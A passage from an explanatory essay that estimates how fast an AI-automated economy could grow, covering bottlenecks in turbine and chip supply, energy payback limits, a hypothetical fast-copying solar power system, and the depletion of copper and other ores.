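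Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers in the early years, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in manufacturing during the boom.

The least realistic part of this calculation is the planner, who knows from the first day what the economy will need ten years later and never hesitates to build. Real investors would hesitate, and robot builders would need time to learn, so the first doubling could take longer than four years. It could also be faster, because years of growing investment in AI may have enlarged the industries that make equipment before full automation arrives. Better production methods, which the model leaves out, would also speed it up. Four years is a reasonable estimate of how long it would take to restructure industry if everyone wanted to, but the evidence is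 too thin to rule out two years or eight.

### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

The current rush to build data centres shows how industry responds when demand for heavy equipment suddenly surges. It also shows which delays come from the time needed to build things and which have other causes. It cannot show how fast an automated economy would grow, because it relies on human workers and cautious owners.

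Gas turbines, which drive the generators in gas-fired power stations, are the clearest example of these delays. Customers ordered about 103 gigawatts of them in 2025, 72 per cent more than the year before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). Factories worldwide can make only 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate quoted in cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*, and American buyers wait six years on average. Many data centres due to open in 2027 would have needed to order their turbines in 2023 or 2024.

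Most of the wait for a turbine is time spent in a queue before manufacturing begins. Orders and reserved production slots at GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, grew from 100 to 116 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026), and reached 122 gigawatts by the end of the third, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova* (2026). The company makes about 20 gigawatts a year, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekanın enerji yarışı türbine takıldı* (2026), so this backlog equals about six years of production. At its competitor Siemens Energy, customers pay 10 to 15 per cent of a turbine's price to reserve a slot for about six months, according to The Insider's *Из-за ИИ-бума европейские покупатели платят за место в многолетних очередях*.

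The queue for gas turbines stems from a shortage of a few parts that are hard to make. In POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*, specialists at the Electric Power Research Institute, an American power-industry research body, name two of them, the forged steel rotors and the blades that sit in the hottest gas. Some manufacturers have delivered large turbines without rotors or blades and fitted them later on site so that construction could continue. Few forges can make the rotors, and many of those already supply several turbine makers. A new supplier also has to prove the quality of its parts before a turbine maker will accept them, which can take a long time for the most advanced blades.

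More factories would shorten the queue, but manufacturers have been slow to build them. Siemens Energy has moved to round-the-clock shifts at existing plants. pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) explains that new production lines are a larger risk. In January 2025, turbine makers' shares fell when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that it said used less energy, because investors feared that data centres would need less power. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect turbine production capacity to grow by about 70 per cent from today's level, to 111 gigawatts a year by 2030, still short of an expected demand of 129 gigawatts. By contrast, the machinery industry in Binder's model doubles within months.

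*Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that high prices will overcome this caution. Power generation is only about 7 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so its owners could afford to pay double for it. Doubling the price of 100 gigawatts of generation would add $100 billion, about twenty years of investment by turbine makers at the present rate. The argument is sound about what buyers can afford, but higher prices have so far brought little new capacity. A new gas-fired plant with a steam turbine to use its waste heat cost less than $1,500 per kilowatt in 2023 and $2,157 in 2025. In an auction for 2028–29, the large American grid operator PJM paid the highest price its rules allow for generating capacity and still fell about 6.8 gigawatts short. New plants and upgrades contributed only about half a gigawatt. However, because the price was capped, the auction does not show how much capacity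 a much higher price would have brought. Wood Mackenzie also expects waits for turbines to start falling by 2027 as new factories open.

Buyers have also found ways round the queue. In April the AI infrastructure company Crusoe ordered 13 turbines based on aircraft engines, with a total capacity of 650 megawatts. Others buy second-hand turbines, but there are too few to make up for much of the delay. Solar panels with batteries are another option, but many buyers in the queue want power at any hour. Each substitute eases the turbine bottleneck but requires more equipment or is less efficient.

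The wait for large transformers is also mostly time spent queuing behind other customers' orders. The factory work on one takes about three months, according to the most detailed lag estimates for an automated economy. Those estimates exclude the queue because the transition model already limits each industry to what its existing equipment can make, so adding the queue would count the same shortage twice.

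Grid connections involve all three kinds of delay. The grid operator has to study how a new power station or data centre would affect the network, often with many other applicants waiting. Authorities have to approve any new line, and then crews have to build it. Some data centre developers in Europe face queues of several years and are considering their own power stations. Robots could speed up construction and AI could do the technical study, but people would still decide how long approval takes. The growth calculations leave out permits, which amounts to assuming that approval is immediate.

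Full automation would remove another cause of today's delays, the shortage of skilled workers. Turbine makers and their suppliers lack welders, machinists and casting specialists, and *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that labour may be the worst shortage in building data centres. Today's waiting times therefore probably overstate the delays an automated economy would face in building the same amount of equipment. But demand for equipment would be far higher in that economy. The owners' reluctance to build for customers who may disappear could also continue, since a lack of workers doesn't cause it.

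### The dispute over chip factories

AI workers run on chips, which depend on a long chain of specialised companies. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, and they arrive more than a year after being ordered, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The factories that house them cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. If chip production could not grow quickly, neither could the number of AI workers, which would delay the rest of the automated economy.

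*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that better intelligence would do little to speed up chip production. A chip goes through thousands of production steps, which interact in ways that engineers do not fully understand. To find out why some chips fail, manufacturers have to process real wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips, and measure the results, so even a perfect analyst would have to wait for the data.

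That is a good reason to expect some physical delay, but much of the present delay has other causes. ASML plans to build its machines 30 per cent faster, partly by shortening its tests, so the present delivery time is not a physical minimum. The memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Micron expect the shortage of their chips to last until 2028 or even 2030. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* suggests that past cycles of boom and bust have made chipmakers cautious about expanding. In 2023 the worst bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. According to the consultancy McKinsey, buyers waited up to 11 months for servers until TSMC added capacity. Electricity then became another obstacle. Supply has still not caught up with demand. The think tank CEPA lists chip factories, packaging and fast memory among the present bottlenecks,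 although TSMC's yearly investment is near the top of a $52–56 billion range.

The main reply is that chips are a small part of what an automated economy has to build. Electronics as a whole makes up only 6.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and data centres make up far less. A long lead time also need not slow a small industry, because firms can order many factories at once, well before they need them. If the economy grows at 0.57 a year and a chip factory takes three years to complete, the economy will be 5.6 times as large when the factory opens as when it was ordered. Investors therefore have to begin 5.6 times as much chip capacity as they would if factories could be built instantly.

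That is expensive for the chip industry but cheap for the economy. If a share c of all equipment has a lag of τ years and the rest has none, the growth rate follows from

g × (1 − c + c × e^(gτ)) = A

If A is again 0.6 and chip factories and their tools make up 1 per cent of all equipment, growth falls only from 0.60 to 0.57 when they take three years to build, and to 0.53 when they take five. If they make up 10 per cent and take three years, growth falls to 0.46. Long lead times in chipmaking would therefore slow steady growth severely only if computing took up a large share of the economy's equipment.

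The reply is weaker for the first few years. Ordering in advance works only if someone has already placed the orders, and the chip factories for the first several years of full automation would be those already under construction when it began. Ordering in parallel also assumes that ASML and its suppliers can expand along with the orders, and even a large budget might not make that happen quickly. The transition model could not reveal such a problem because it treats chips as part of a broad electronics sector, which a planner can expand as a whole without running out of any particular machine. The shortage would mainly affect the computing that replaces human thought, since many of the simpler chips that control motors and factory equipment come from older production lines that don't need EUV machines.

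How long chip production would delay the build-up depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. On the central estimate used in the growth calculations, ten million AI chips could do the work of about 160 million people, roughly the whole American workforce. At the upper end of the plausible range for computing needs, the same work would take a billion chips. Chip factories would hardly delay the build-up in the first case, but in the second they could delay it for years, even if steel mills and machine-tool factories had spare capacity.

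## How the energy cost of energy limits the speed of growth

Supplying energy takes energy. Building a solar farm takes electricity to purify silicon, heat to melt glass and fuel to move the parts, and the farm adds no net energy to the economy until it has generated as much as its construction used. Waiting for turbines slows the first few doublings, but the energy needed to build power stations slows later doublings too, because existing stations have to supply it.

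### The payback bound

Suppose an economy gets all its energy from one kind of power plant. Call its yearly energy output E and the plants' energy payback time T, in years. Adding one unit to yearly output then costs T units of energy. An economy growing at a rate g adds gE to its yearly output each year, at a cost of gTE. It has only E to spend, so

g ≤ 1/T

With a payback time T of one year, the growth rate g cannot exceed 1.0 per year, and output cannot double in less than 0.69 years. This minimum is shorter than the payback time because plants finished early help power the building of later ones. Building new plants takes a share gT of all energy. Real growth must be slower than the limit, because at the limit new plants would take all the energy and leave none for other uses.

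Engineers worked out this bound for climate policy before anyone applied it to AI. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) cites a 2009 paper by J. M. Pearce for the rule that a clean technology can cut emissions while it grows only if it grows more slowly than the inverse of its payback time. *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth* (Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi, 2010) calls this limit the critical growth rate. A fleet growing at that rate yields no net energy, even if each plant would yield net energy over its lifetime.

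Solar power shows how large the effect can be. Michael Dale and Sally Benson projected that solar panels could supply about 10 per cent of the world's electricity by 2020 (reported in pv magazine, *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer*, 2013). At the energy payback times of 2013, making and installing new panels would have used 9 per cent of the world's electricity, or nine-tenths of what the panels produced. If the energy needed for each panel kept falling as it had been, they would use less than 2 per cent.

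The payback bound depends on how much energy it takes to make a panel, so even an economy with unlimited empty desert and sunlight would face it. The bound applies only to an energy system that has to power its own growth. While solar power is a small part of the supply, coal and gas can power the panel factories, and solar can grow faster than its own payback time allows.

Energy analysts more often quote the energy return on investment, which is the energy a plant delivers over its whole life divided by the energy used on it. This ratio is a poor guide to how fast the energy supply can grow. A panel that recovers the energy used on it in one year and lasts 25 years has a return of 25. A panel that recovers it in ten days and lasts two months has a return of only six, yet a fleet of such panels could double in a week. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) surveys estimates of the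 lowest return that can sustain a society, which range from 1.1 to 15. Those estimates concern whether enough energy is left over to live on, not how fast the supply can grow.

Lemoine also adds energy to a standard growth model and asks which energy sources could keep output per person rising without technical progress. Coal can only hold it steady, but solar panels can raise it because factories can use the panels' energy to make more panels. This requires a high enough energy return. It also requires either that energy can replace other inputs in making panels, or that robots make the panels and are themselves made by robots using energy. Full automation would meet the robot condition, so whether output per person kept rising would depend on the energy return.

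World energy use has grown much more slowly than the payback bound allows. Jarvis, in *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society*, links this growth, about 2.5 per cent a year over the long run, to an energy return of two to one, received over about 40 years. This rate reflects how people have chosen to invest energy across the whole economy, and an economy that put most of its energy into expansion could grow much faster.

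### Solar power as the slowest industry to copy

Other industries also have a payback time, which is the time their equipment needs to produce enough of their own product to replace itself, counting what their suppliers use. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates these times from the 2017 American tables, assuming robot workers, round-the-clock operation and no equipment that exists only for people.

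| Industry | Payback time with today's fuels | Payback time in an all-electric solar economy |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

With today's fuels, the growth limit set by any single industry is far above the growth rate of the whole economy. Oil and gas extraction could grow at 9 a year if it had to supply only its own product, but the whole economy grows at 1.15 a year because it has to copy everything at once. (The 1.15 is higher than the 0.88 for a similar economy in Part 3, probably because it leaves out construction delays.) In the solar economy, electric power alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, not far above the 0.48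 for the economy as a whole.

Switching to solar lengthens the payback time of electric power so much because solar panels require nearly all their energy input before they generate any electricity, while a gas-fired station needs little equipment for its output and burns its fuel as it generates power. The switch raises the economy's doubling time from about 7 months to 17. Binder elsewhere puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one, which is plausible once construction time is counted.

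A separate estimate gives similar payback times. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (2026) reviews panels that combine silicon with perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light well even in very thin layers. The median laboratory-scale panel takes 1.3 years in a sunny place to return the energy that went into it. That figure follows the usual convention of counting each unit of solar electricity as the larger amount of energy the existing grid would use to generate it. Without that adjustment, the panel takes about 2.8 years to deliver as much electricity as the energy that went into it. The right figure for a solar economy lies between the two, depending on how much of the input is electricity rather than heat, and 1.6 years falls in that range.

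### How little energy a material can take

The energy payback time of equipment depends on how many kilograms of material it needs and how much energy each kilogram takes to produce. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy per kilogram, which is the Gibbs free energy of forming the material from its natural source. Iron ore, for example, is essentially rust, and separating the iron from the oxygen takes at least this much energy by any method.

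Industry is already fairly close to the minimum energy needed to produce the most important metals. Steel takes about 13 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, compared with a minimum of 6.6 MJ, and aluminium takes 76 MJ, compared with a minimum of 29 MJ. Part of the gap exists because these figures count the fuel burned to generate electricity, not the electricity itself. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum, and that ratio has barely changed despite decades of engineering.

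Copper is different because most of it comes from ores that contain sulphur, and burning off the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. Making copper could therefore yield energy in principle, but it actually takes about 37 MJ per kilogram, largely because producers have to crush so much low-grade ore.

Closing the remaining gaps would not always speed up growth. A furnace that wastes less heat needs more heat exchangers and finer controls, so it saves energy but each copy requires more equipment. Some gaps also remain because every attempt to close them has failed. For example, titanium producers still use an energy-intensive process because no replacement has worked.

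Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric motors and pumps are already about 90 per cent efficient and the best solar panels more than 40 per cent, so nobody can make them ten or a hundred times more efficient. This is correct, and it rules out any forecast that relies on such gains. But energy payback time can also fall because equipment gets lighter. A panel with the same efficiency but a hundredth of the material would have about a hundredth of the payback time, and today's panels contain a lot of glass, metal and silicon so that they can last for decades.

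### A power system designed to be copied

Part 4 takes that idea to its limit, with a solar power system designed to last one year instead of the usual 25.

The panels are sheets of plastic film, which robots unroll over the ground and fix with steel staples. Two perovskite layers, each half a micrometre thick, absorb the light. A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams, including the staples. The film converts about 25 per cent of the sunlight into electricity, well below the efficiency of the best panels in Vinding's comparison. Copper cables carry the current to converters that raise the voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers take it to users 1,000 kilometres away.

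Batteries are harder to make light because chemical bonds limit how much energy a kilogram of matter can store. Making the storage material can also take a lot of energy, because it involves changing bonds of similar strength. The design therefore uses iron-air batteries, whose storage material takes almost no energy to produce. These batteries turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

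Making the whole system takes 0.90 MJ of energy for each watt of average output. One watt delivers a megajoule in a million seconds, or 11.6 days, so the system delivers as much energy as it took to make in about ten days.

| Part of the system | Energy cost today (MJ per watt) | Payback time today | Payback time at the thermodynamic floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
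| Cables, converters and transmission | 0.572 | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

Moving the electricity takes more energy than capturing it. The system would return the energy used to build it in 4.3 days if the users were next to the panels, but in 28 days if they were 3,000 kilometres away. Over long distances, batteries save energy overall, because a line without them must carry the full midday peak and sit idle all night, so it needs about two and a half times as much metal for the same average power.

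### Counting the factories

The ten-day figure includes the energy that goes directly into the system but not the energy used to build the smelters, film plants and trucks needed to produce it. Today this hardly matters, because a smelter works for decades and the energy used to build it is spread over a huge output. In a fast-growing economy, however, most smelters are new. At a steady growth rate g, the average age of equipment is 1/g, so if an economy grows at 5 per cent a day, its smelters are on average only 20 days old.

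An aluminium smelting cell shows how the calculation works. The cell embodies 2.6 terajoules (TJ), and the metal it makes in a year embodies 62 TJ, so it takes about 16 days to process as much energy as it cost. Aluminium accounts for almost 3 of the 10.4 days of payback. If the average cell is 16 days old, the cells themselves add roughly another 3 days, and if it is 160 days old they add only 0.3. Multiplying each step's direct payback time by the processing time of its equipment, and adding up all 36 steps, gives 154. With time in days, the payback time including factories is then 10.4 + 154g, and the fastest possible growth satisfies

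1/g = 10.4 + 154g

This rearranges to 154g² + 10.4g − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is g = 0.0536 per day. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0536, or about 13 days. At that rate the average machine is 19 days old, and the factories add about 8 days to the payback time.

Delays lengthen the doubling time to about 16 days. The design allows two to three weeks to build most factories and up to five weeks for the hottest, because furnace linings crack if they are heated too quickly. Refining copper electrically takes a week, and a solar field that robots finish at sunset generates no power until morning. Adding up to twelve days for transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain would lengthen the doubling time to at most about a month.

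### How far the assumptions could be wrong

The same formula shows how much the answer depends on its inputs.

| Assumption | Doubling time of the energy system |
|---|---|
| Factories cost no energy | 7 days |
| Central estimate, without delays | 13 days |
| Central estimate, with delays | 16 days |
| Factories take ten times as much energy to build | 31 days |
| Factories take a year to build | 51 days |
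| The whole system and its factories take ten times as much energy | 81 days |

The errors slow growth less than proportionally, because a slower-growing economy has older factories and can spread their energy cost over more output. Even in the worst case in the table, growth is several times faster than today's solar equipment would allow.

The film is the boldest part of the design. Making it would take less than an eight-hundredth as much energy per watt of peak output as making the laboratory panels in *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment*. Most of the energy used to make those panels goes into silicon wafers and glass, and the film has neither. If the film took ten times as much energy as planned, the system's energy payback time would rise from 10 days to 26, and if it took a hundred times as much, to about six months. Makers of perovskite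 panels also still struggle with slow production, low yields and variation between batches. AI engineers might solve these problems, but the calculation assumes that they will. It also leaves out mineral supply, though caesium and iodine for the perovskite would run short after a few doublings of world energy use.

Durability would matter little while growth was fast. Nobody has shown that such film survives a year outdoors, and researchers have run the batteries' catalyst for only hundreds of hours. But even if the whole power system wore out after three months instead of a year, the doubling time would still be about 13 days. By the time the first panels wore out, the fleet would be more than a hundred times larger, and replacing them would take under 1 per cent of its output. Replacement would take a large share of output only when growth slowed.

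The factory estimates rest on weaker evidence. The AI model Claude helped develop the power system, listed the materials for the lightest workable version of each factory, and estimated how long each would take to build. Nobody has built any of these factories. But even with the amounts of equipment that American industry uses today, the same power system would double in about 32 days, so the lighter factories account for only part of the speed. The construction times are more doubtful, because the estimates are two to three weeks, while most factories now take one to two years.

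This design is the only public attempt Epoch AI knows of to work out what abundant AI labour could do with a specific technology (*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, 2026). Calculations of this kind have sometimes proved correct decades later. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples, and nobody has counted the calculations that failed.

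The calculation covers mining, smelting and the energy needed to build the trucks and robots that deliver and install the system. Its largest omission is how fast the industries that make robots, vehicles and chips could expand. These industries have long supply chains, and Binder thinks they might limit growth more than energy does. In the model of the present economy, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other equipment then limit growth. An economy without fossil fuels would gain more from better energy technology, since its maximum growth rate starts at only 0.48 a year. But for the whole economy to double in weeks, every other industry would need improvements as large as those proposed for solar power, and no comparable design exists for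 a machine-tool or robot factory.

### Fossil fuels, fission and fusion

At the thermodynamic floor, fossil fuels and nuclear power would have payback times of days to weeks, much like solar, so the choice among the three depends less on payback than on fuel, climate and building time. Wind and water power are too limited to support a much larger economy.

Fossil fuels offer the fastest start with present machines. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, while coal and gas could last much longer, but burning them would do unacceptable damage to the climate before they ran out. Fossil fuels could still power the factories that make the first large generation of solar panels, so the payback bound would not apply until solar supplied most of the energy. Lemoine finds a similar sequence in the growth model, where an economy may need to use coal and oil before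 it can make the initial investment in solar power.

Fission reactors are slow to build. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) shows that when construction takes much longer than an industry would otherwise need to reproduce itself, the industry's growth rate is about one divided by the construction time. If reactors took five years to build, fission could grow at about 0.2 a year and double in three and a half years. The formula for lags in the previous section gives a slightly higher rate, 0.27 a year, for reactors that need all their construction energy at the start and generate that much energy in one year of operation. Robots could build reactors faster than people do, but a reactor is still large and produces nothing until it is complete, whereas a solar field can start generating power one strip at a time. Fusion plants would probably be larger and slower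 to build, and no commercial one exists.

### Molecular-scale manufacturing

Machines that assembled products molecule by molecule might copy themselves much faster than any factory could. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop such nanotechnology early, without needing an industrial explosion first, in which case robots would multiply faster from the start. These machines could also make very thin panels with little waste, and they might not need large factories.

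Even tiny machines could not use less energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Freeing a kilogram of aluminium from its ore takes at least 29 MJ by any method, and the electricity would still have to be stored for the night and transmitted to its users. Part 4 concludes that a system with storage and long-distance transmission would still take weeks to double, even with nanotechnology. This may be slightly too strict. At the thermodynamic minimum, the 1,000-kilometre system recovers the energy used to build it in 3.4 days. If its factories took almost no energy to build, it could double in about four days, including processing delays. But real processes can approach the minimum only by running very slowly, which would slow growth, so the true limit for such a system probably lies between four days and two weeks.

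Nanotechnology would help most if it made transmission unnecessary. Machines that used energy where they collected it would need little more than the panels, and Part 4 does not rule out doubling times of several days for them. Some algae double in a couple of hours on sunlight, but molecular machines would also have to do the work of ordinary industry. Epoch AI notes that hardly anyone has tried to estimate how hard it would be for even a very large workforce of AI researchers to develop such machines.

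## Ores and fuels: how much material can be extracted, and at what cost

Even the lightest solar film needs mined metals, and so do the smelters and robots that would make it. Using a metal rarely destroys it, but mining depletes the ores in which it is concentrated. A metal can therefore become expensive to obtain while the Earth still contains plenty of it.

Recycling can supply little of the metal needed by an economy that doubles every year. If machines last 20 years, today's scrap comes from machines built 20 doublings ago, when the economy was a millionth of its present size. Even if machines lasted only three years, scrap would supply at most an eighth of the metal for new ones. Most of the metal must therefore be mined, and recycling matters mainly once growth slows.

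### Reserves, resources and the crust

The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) describes reserves as the working inventory of mining companies. Proving that a deposit is worth mining takes expensive drilling, so most companies prove only enough ore for 20 or 30 years of mining, as Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016) explain in *Mineral Resources*. Some large mines have had about 20 years of reserves left for more than a century.

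World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. Estimated resources, which include undiscovered deposits, also grew from 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970 to about 5 billion. New discoveries, higher prices and better technology turn resources into reserves.

The copper still in the ground totals about 5 billion tonnes, less what miners have extracted since 2015. *Copper*, the USGS summary for the metal (Flanagan, 2026), reports that identified deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper as of 2015, and that undiscovered deposits hold an estimated 3.5 billion more. Binder's series gives two different totals. Part 1 gives 5 to 6 billion tonnes, with 2.1 billion of it in identified deposits, but that 2.1 billion includes 600 million tonnes that miners had already extracted. Part 4 gives a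 total of only 1.5 billion, which matches the USGS figure for unmined copper in identified deposits alone.

Meinert and colleagues also treat the 2.1 billion tonnes as available, and conclude that identified copper is about twice what the world will need up to 2050. The correct figure is one and a half to two times their projected need of 750 to 990 million tonnes, which is still enough. They mention a much larger estimate by Kesler and Wilkinson of 89 billion tonnes within mineable depths, which comes from a largely hypothetical model of how deposits form and move through the crust.

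Those projections assume ordinary growth. The table applies the depletion formula from the first section to current mine output of 23 million tonnes a year.

| Copper in the ground | Million tonnes | Lasts at present output | Lasts if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 980 | 43 years | 4.9 years |
| Identified resources | 1,500 | 65 years | 5.5 years |
| Identified and undiscovered resources | 5,000 | 217 years | 7.2 years |
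| Kesler and Wilkinson's estimate | 89,000 | 3,900 years | 11.4 years |

Reserves took half a century to grow by a factor of three and a half. If the economy doubled every year, reserves would have to grow that much in about two years to keep pace.

### Why poorer ore costs more

Copper production has two main stages. Miners dig up the ore, crush it and separate the copper minerals from the waste, which leaves a concentrate of about 30 per cent copper. Smelters and refineries then turn the concentrate into metal. Smelting a tonne of copper takes the same effort whatever the original ore, but the effort of mining and crushing is proportional to the amount of rock. Mining effort per tonne of metal is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the ore grade, so halving the grade roughly doubles the effort.

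This rule is a compromise between two sets of measurements that Binder cites. Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises energy use over the whole supply chain by only about half, because the energy used in smelting does not change. Koppelaar and Koppelaar studied only mining and milling and found a steeper rise than the rule predicts, because poorer ores also need finer grinding.

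The rule holds only while the metal forms mineral grains of its own. According to *Earth resources* (Skinner, 1979), scarce metals often don't, because their atoms replace atoms of similar size in the crystals of common minerals. Lead, for instance, replaces potassium in mica and feldspar. Ordinary rock-forming processes can raise its concentration to 20 times the crustal average without producing any lead mineral. Separate minerals generally start to form only when a metal reaches about 0.1 per cent of the rock.

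A mill can separate grains of copper mineral from crushed rock, but extracting copper atoms from a mica crystal would require breaking down the mica chemically. To estimate the energy needed, Skinner used studies of extracting aluminium from clay, a similar mineral.

| Copper content of the rock | Energy if copper forms separate sulphide grains (MJ per kg) | Energy if copper is inside mica (MJ per kg) |
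|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 123 | 852 |
| 0.1% | 585 | 5,680 |
| 0.01% | 5,430 | 56,400 |

These figures reflect the methods of the 1970s, and the first is more than three times the 37 MJ per kilogram that Part 4 uses for copper today, so the ratios between them are more useful. At the same grade, extracting copper from mica takes about ten times as much energy as extracting it from sulphide grains. Common rock also has much less copper than even the poorest sulphide ores, which contain around 0.1 per cent. Going from those ores to rock with 0.01 per cent copper would multiply the energy needed by nearly a hundred. Skinner called this jump the mineralogical barrier, and Binder puts it at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

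The barrier applies to metals that make up less than 0.01 per cent of the crust, such as copper, lead, zinc, tin, silver and gold. *The mineralogical barrier in space* describes their distribution as two humps, a large one at very low grades and a small one made up of ore bodies. Skinner estimated that ore minerals hold between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the crust's scarce metal. The barrier's exact position is uncertain because Skinner had no measurement of the maximum copper content of large bodies of common rock. There may also be deposits between the two humps. Nodules on the deep-sea floor contain up to 1.5 per cent copper, but it is trapped inside manganese oxides, and processing them would take roughly as much energy as processing a silicate of the same grade.

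### Copper in a larger economy

Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly as much copper as people have mined so far, about 800 million tonnes. Part 1 of the series estimates how low an ore grade miners would have to use to get it. The last column below applies Skinner's split between mining and smelting energy to those grades.

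| Size of the capital stock | New copper needed (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment per tonne | Energy per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | none | 0.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 times | 2.6 times |

The lower rows are much less certain. The best grade curves cover about 1.8 billion tonnes of copper, so the fivefold case extends past the data. The tenfold case would need more copper than the USGS expects to exist in identified and undiscovered deposits combined. Its marginal grade is also close to the barrier, where Binder thinks the smooth curve probably no longer holds.

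A fast-growing economy would not copy everything that contains copper. In the United States, 42 per cent of copper products go into building construction and 10 per cent into consumer goods, while industrial machinery takes only 7 per cent. Mines would still have to expand greatly. Copying the whole stock in one year would take 35 years of mine output at the present rate.

Poorer ores alone would hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new equipment. Part 1 estimates that the extra equipment for metal mining would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. This estimate covers only the first several doublings, before the mineralogical barrier matters.

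Copper scarcity is also less of a constraint because aluminium can replace copper as a conductor. Aluminium conducts 61 per cent as well as copper for the same cross-section but has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable carrying the same current needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but weighs only half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times larger and heavier. Aluminium takes 76 MJ per kilogram to make, so the half kilogram that replaces a kilogram of copper takes about as much energy as the copper does. If the energy needed to produce copper rose further, aluminium would become the less energy-intensive conductor. Flanagan lists other substitutes already in use, including optical fibre for telephone cable and plastic for water pipes.

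### Abundant metals and scarce ones

The metals that a growing economy needs most are the most common. Iron makes up 5.8 per cent of the continental crust and aluminium 8 per cent, so neither faces the mineralogical barrier. The best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst, and mining ten times as much would raise the equipment needed per tonne by at most 40 per cent. The main cost of producing aluminium is electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal. If bauxite, its usual ore, ran short, producers could extract aluminium from clays.

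Nickel mining is harder to expand because little nickel is in rich deposits. The richest tenth of deposits holds only 1.7 per cent of the world's nickel resources, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for iron and zinc. Part 1 estimates that nickel mining would need 2.5 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy five times as large. Seabed nodules in one region of the Pacific also contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly twice the reserves on land. Nobody had mined them commercially by 2025, mainly because the international regulator had not finished its rules.

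Cobalt comes almost entirely as a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so its supply cannot grow on its own, but cobalt-free batteries are already common. Dysprosium, a rare-earth metal that magnets need to work at high temperatures, is similarly constrained because it always occurs with larger amounts of other rare earths. Getting enough might mean processing 50 to 100 times its mass in unwanted material.

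Reserves of gold and silver equal only 20 and 23 years of present output, according to USGS figures cited in tas's *Mineral Basic Statistics*. Because of how companies manage reserves, these figures are a poor guide to when either metal will run out. One reader of Binder's series estimated that extracting the two metals from common rock at today's rate would cost more than the whole economy produces. Users would look for alternatives long before paying that. Meinert and colleagues explain that a tenfold price rise would bring poorer deposits into production and lead people to use less of the metal or switch to another.

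### Materials for very large solar power

We can check the solar film design in Part 4 against known deposits of each element. The design would deliver 6 petawatts (PW) if it covered all land. A petawatt is 1,000 terawatts (TW), or about 50 times present world energy use. Material quantities are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | For 100 TW | For 1 PW | For 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
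| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | no estimate |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | no estimate |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Zinc | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
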